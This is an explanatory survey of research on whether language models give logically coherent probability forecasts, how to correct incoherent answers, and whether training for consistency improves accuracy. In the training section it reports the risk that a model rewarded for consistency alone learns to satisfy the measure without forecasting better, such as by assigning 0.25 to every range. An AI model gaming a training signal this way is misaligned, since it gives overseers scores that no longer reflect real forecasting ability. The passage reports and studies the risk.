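The accuracy theorem guarantees that moving to the nearest coherent credences improves the total score over a fixed set of exactly related questions. ArbitrageForecaster instead returns one answer from each set and generates a new set for the next question. This difference may explain why accuracy failed to improve despite the theorem, but Paleka and colleagues did not test the cause.

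A correction can improve the total score while making one answer worse. In the earlier rain example, the model gives 0.8 for rain and 0.4 for no rain. If the question is only about rain, the system returns only the corrected probability of rain, 0.71. On a rainy day, this is less accurate than the original 0.8. The correction brings a larger improvement in the probability of no rain, which falls from 0.4 to 0.29, but the system doesn't return that answer.

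Generating new sets causes a further problem, which Paleka and colleagues illustrate with paraphrases. Suppose the model answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system answers the original question by combining 0.5 with 0.6, which gives about 0.55, and the first paraphrase by combining 0.6 with 0.7, which gives about 0.65. The two answers are as far apart as before, and because each has risen by 0.05, both are less accurate if the event does not happen. Correcting all three answers as one set would give about 0.6 for each and reduce their total squared error by about 0.02 whether or not the event happened.

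The questions in each set must also have exactly the intended logical relation. A language model wrote the negations and combinations, including the detailed rules for deciding each outcome, and another query filtered out sets that did not fit the intended pattern. If some faulty sets got through, the system corrected conflicts that were not real.

None of this explains why negation did harm while paraphrasing seemed to help. One possibility is that the model answers negated questions less accurately. After one round of correction by negation, the average squared error rose from 0.185 to 0.204. If the correction had been a simple average of the direct answer and the one implied by the negation, the implied answers must have had an error of at least

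2 × 0.204 − 0.185 = 0.223.

This estimate is rough because the actual correction averages log-odds. It suggests the system was giving good answers and worse ones equal weight, which can make the better answers less accurate, as in the statistical models described earlier. A paraphrase is more likely to be as good as the original, in which case averaging helps.

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives an extreme example of good answers that conflict with poor ones. In it, an event happens half the time, and a model always gives the right answer about the event, 0 or 1, but always answers 0.5 about its negation. Both kinds of answer are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often things happen, yet every pair is incoherent. The nearest coherent correction changes 0 and 0.5 to 0.25 and 0.75, and 1 and 0.5 to 0.75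 and 0.25. This halves the total squared error, from 0.25 to 0.125. But the answers about the event, which were perfect, are now off by 0.25, and neither kind of answer is calibrated any more.

Kato also shows that a model can pass every coherence check with answers unrelated to the truth, so these checks can prove miscalibration but not calibration. In a study of four systems that classify inputs by answering questions about them, conflicts among the answers were enough to show miscalibration in all seven combinations of system and data set that went beyond the pilot. The lower bounds on the average error ranged from 0.029 to 0.194. Each bound applies to a whole set of questions, and Kato proves that it cannot be assigned to a single question without assumptions about the others.

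### Asking one at a time or all together

More recent models still give incoherent answers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) collected 365,100 answers about stock returns from 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in a certain range or combination of ranges. Four ranges and their combinations gave 14 events, and they asked about each event in a separate session.

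A linear program then found the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. The answers can be made coherent by changing each one by at most this amount, and no smaller limit would be enough. For credences of 0.8 and 0.4, the amount is 0.1. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined. Betting a third of a dollar on each of the three answers guarantees a profit of just over 1 cent.

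The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, almost a hundred times as much. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. But the models ranked similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This result has some of the same limits as the earlier correlations. It covers one kind of question, and some models' training data extended past the dates in the sample, which may have made them look more accurate. It also compares different models, so it does not show how correcting a model's answers affects its accuracy.

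Andrews and Sarkar did test several ways of asking GPT-OSS-120B for more coherent answers:

- **Averaging repeated answers.** This helped only a little, because 95 percent of the answers were identical in all five repetitions. Most of the incoherence was not random noise.
- **Providing the counts.** When the prompt stated how many past returns fell in each range, incoherence fell. When it told the model to count them itself and then apply its judgment, incoherence rose sharply.
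- **Asking about an event and its complement together.** This reduced incoherence, while pairing events with a looser logical connection increased it.
- **Asking about all 14 events at once.** The remaining incoherence was about as small as rounding would produce.

The last result resembles the finding that people notice conflicts mainly among beliefs that come to mind together. Asking for all 14 answers together also takes one query instead of 14. However, the experiment measured only the coherence of the joint answers, not their accuracy, and a model can give coherent answers without forecasting any better.

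Adding an irrelevant remark could make the answers far less coherent, in some cases increasing incoherence tenfold. The largest effects came from "my gut says the probability is around 70%" and a remark about feeling optimistic, but a mention of the user's morning coffee also increased incoherence significantly. The gut-feeling remark probably pulls every answer toward 0.7, including the answers about an event and its complement, so those two sum to more than 1. If so, the errors move together, and subtracting similar amounts from both answers is a sensible correction, though removing the remark would be better.

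### Conflicts that survive rewording

Averaging works better when a model's answers change from one attempt to the next. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) separated this noise from lasting conflict in seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts, and every question had a known correct probability.

In one example, three sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The model gives the probability of closure directly. In separate sessions, it also gives the probability that one source, a newspaper, is careful, and the probability of closure if the newspaper is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers fit together:

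0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash compared each model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Other models had larger gaps, mainly when the prompt described the evidence in words or the claim had several linked parts.

Potash asked some questions in three wordings to detect noise. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap of 0.26 in log-odds, or roughly 6 percentage points near a probability of one half. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging over wordings should remove much of its incoherence. Many of Gemini's gaps persisted across wordings, so asking again would not remove them. They also differed from question to question, so a fixed adjustment to all of Gemini's answers would not remove them either.

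Large gaps were a sign of error in every model. When the gap exceeded 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1. Potash calculated this from a single wording, so the result does not separate noise from lasting conflict. Part of the link is unavoidable, because two answers that should be equal cannot both be close to the truth if they are far apart.

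Knowing that something is wrong does not settle which answer to change. For the five models with enough large gaps to compare, the better answer depended on the model:

| Model | Large gaps | Error of the direct answer | Error of the implied answer | How often the implied answer was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 50% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 50% |
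| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 28% |

The errors are in log-odds. Replacing the direct answer with the implied one would usually make Gemini's answers more accurate and Haiku's less accurate. Someone correcting a model's answers could use a record like this to set the weights, although the estimates are rough because there are only 16 to 32 cases per model.

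Longer reasoning did not seem to help. When a model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more or less coherent. Together with the results from stock returns, this suggests that reasoning about related questions together helps more than spending extra computation on each one separately, though no experiment here compared the two directly.

### Training models to be consistent

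Correcting answers after the fact requires extra queries every time, so researchers have considered training models to be consistent in the first place. In *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) call a model coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to equivalent prompts, such as a question and its paraphrase. This is a much narrower requirement than satisfying the probability axioms. Their method replaces a model with the nearest coherent model, using a measure of distance from the same family as those in the accuracy theorem. They prove that this must bring the model closer to an ideal one.

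Suppose a model answers 0.8 to one wording of a question and 0.6 to another, equally common wording. Under squared distance, the method changes both answers to 0.7. This lowers the average squared error by 0.01 whatever the ideal answer is, as long as it is the same for both wordings. Averaging two estimates reduces a person's error in the same way.

The main assumption is that the ideal model is coherent. If two prompts only look equivalent and the ideal answers really are 0.8 and 0.6, the correction makes both worse. Mohri and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee for ideal models that are nearly coherent. Under squared distance, improvement is certain if the ideal model's squared distance from coherence is less than a quarter of the squared distance that the correction moves the trained model. The guarantee is weaker when the method uses only a sample of prompts. The paper is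 theoretical and does not test whether accuracy rises on questions that were not used in training.

Isaiah Andrews has proposed using de Finetti's theorem on Dutch books for training as well as evaluation. Andrews and Sarkar explain that the linear program gives an exact score for a whole set of answers without knowing the outcomes, and that this score may be a less noisy training signal than a learned reward. They did not train a model with it, so their experiment does not show whether it would improve accuracy. LawZero, an AI safety organization, has a related plan for a system called Scientist AI. According to Potash, the training penalizes inconsistent probabilities among possible explanations of the data.

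Rewarding consistency alone would be risky because, as Paleka and colleagues warn, a model might learn to satisfy a consistency measure without forecasting any better. In the stock experiment, for example, a model could earn a perfect score by ignoring the returns and always giving each of the four ranges a probability of 0.25. Mohri and colleagues limit this risk by requiring the corrected model to stay as close as possible to the original, which preserves much of what the original learned.

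*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which accuracy did rise. The paper uses "coherence" in a third sense, to mean how well a model can predict a set of answers from one another. The measure adds up the log-probability of the first answer, of the second given the first, and so on. In the paper's example, people who put mayonnaise on burgers also put it on fries. Mustard is a more common answer than mayonnaise for burgers, and ketchup is more common for fries, but the method would favor mayonnaise for both because that pair has a probability of 0.3, while mustard and ketchup together have only 0.175.

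To find such sets, the method starts with an answer to every question, then repeatedly picks a question and has the model answer it again with its answers to the others in view. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods that favor answers that are easy to describe, using the probability model closest to the source of the true answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of one kind, a lower bound on accuracy in very unlikely bad cases. They argue that a pretrained language model is the closest one available in practice, but caution that another method could do better on typical problems.

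One experiment tested the method on grade-school math problems with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Over 100 runs of 100 problems each, average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent in the best setting, although the model had no correct answers to learn from. On 200 held-out problems, accuracy rose from about 30 to 40 percent. The model's developer had reported 44.4 percent on the same benchmark under different conditions, so the method may have brought out ability the model already had.

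The runs also showed that too much searching for coherence can reduce accuracy. In early trials, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set that were easy to predict from one another but often wrong. The researchers reduced this by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original context. Even then, accuracy within each run peaked at 45.9 percent on average, typically about halfway through, and fell to 35.6 percent by the end. Part of that peak is luck, since it is the best of many noisy rounds, and stopping there would have required knowing the correct answers.
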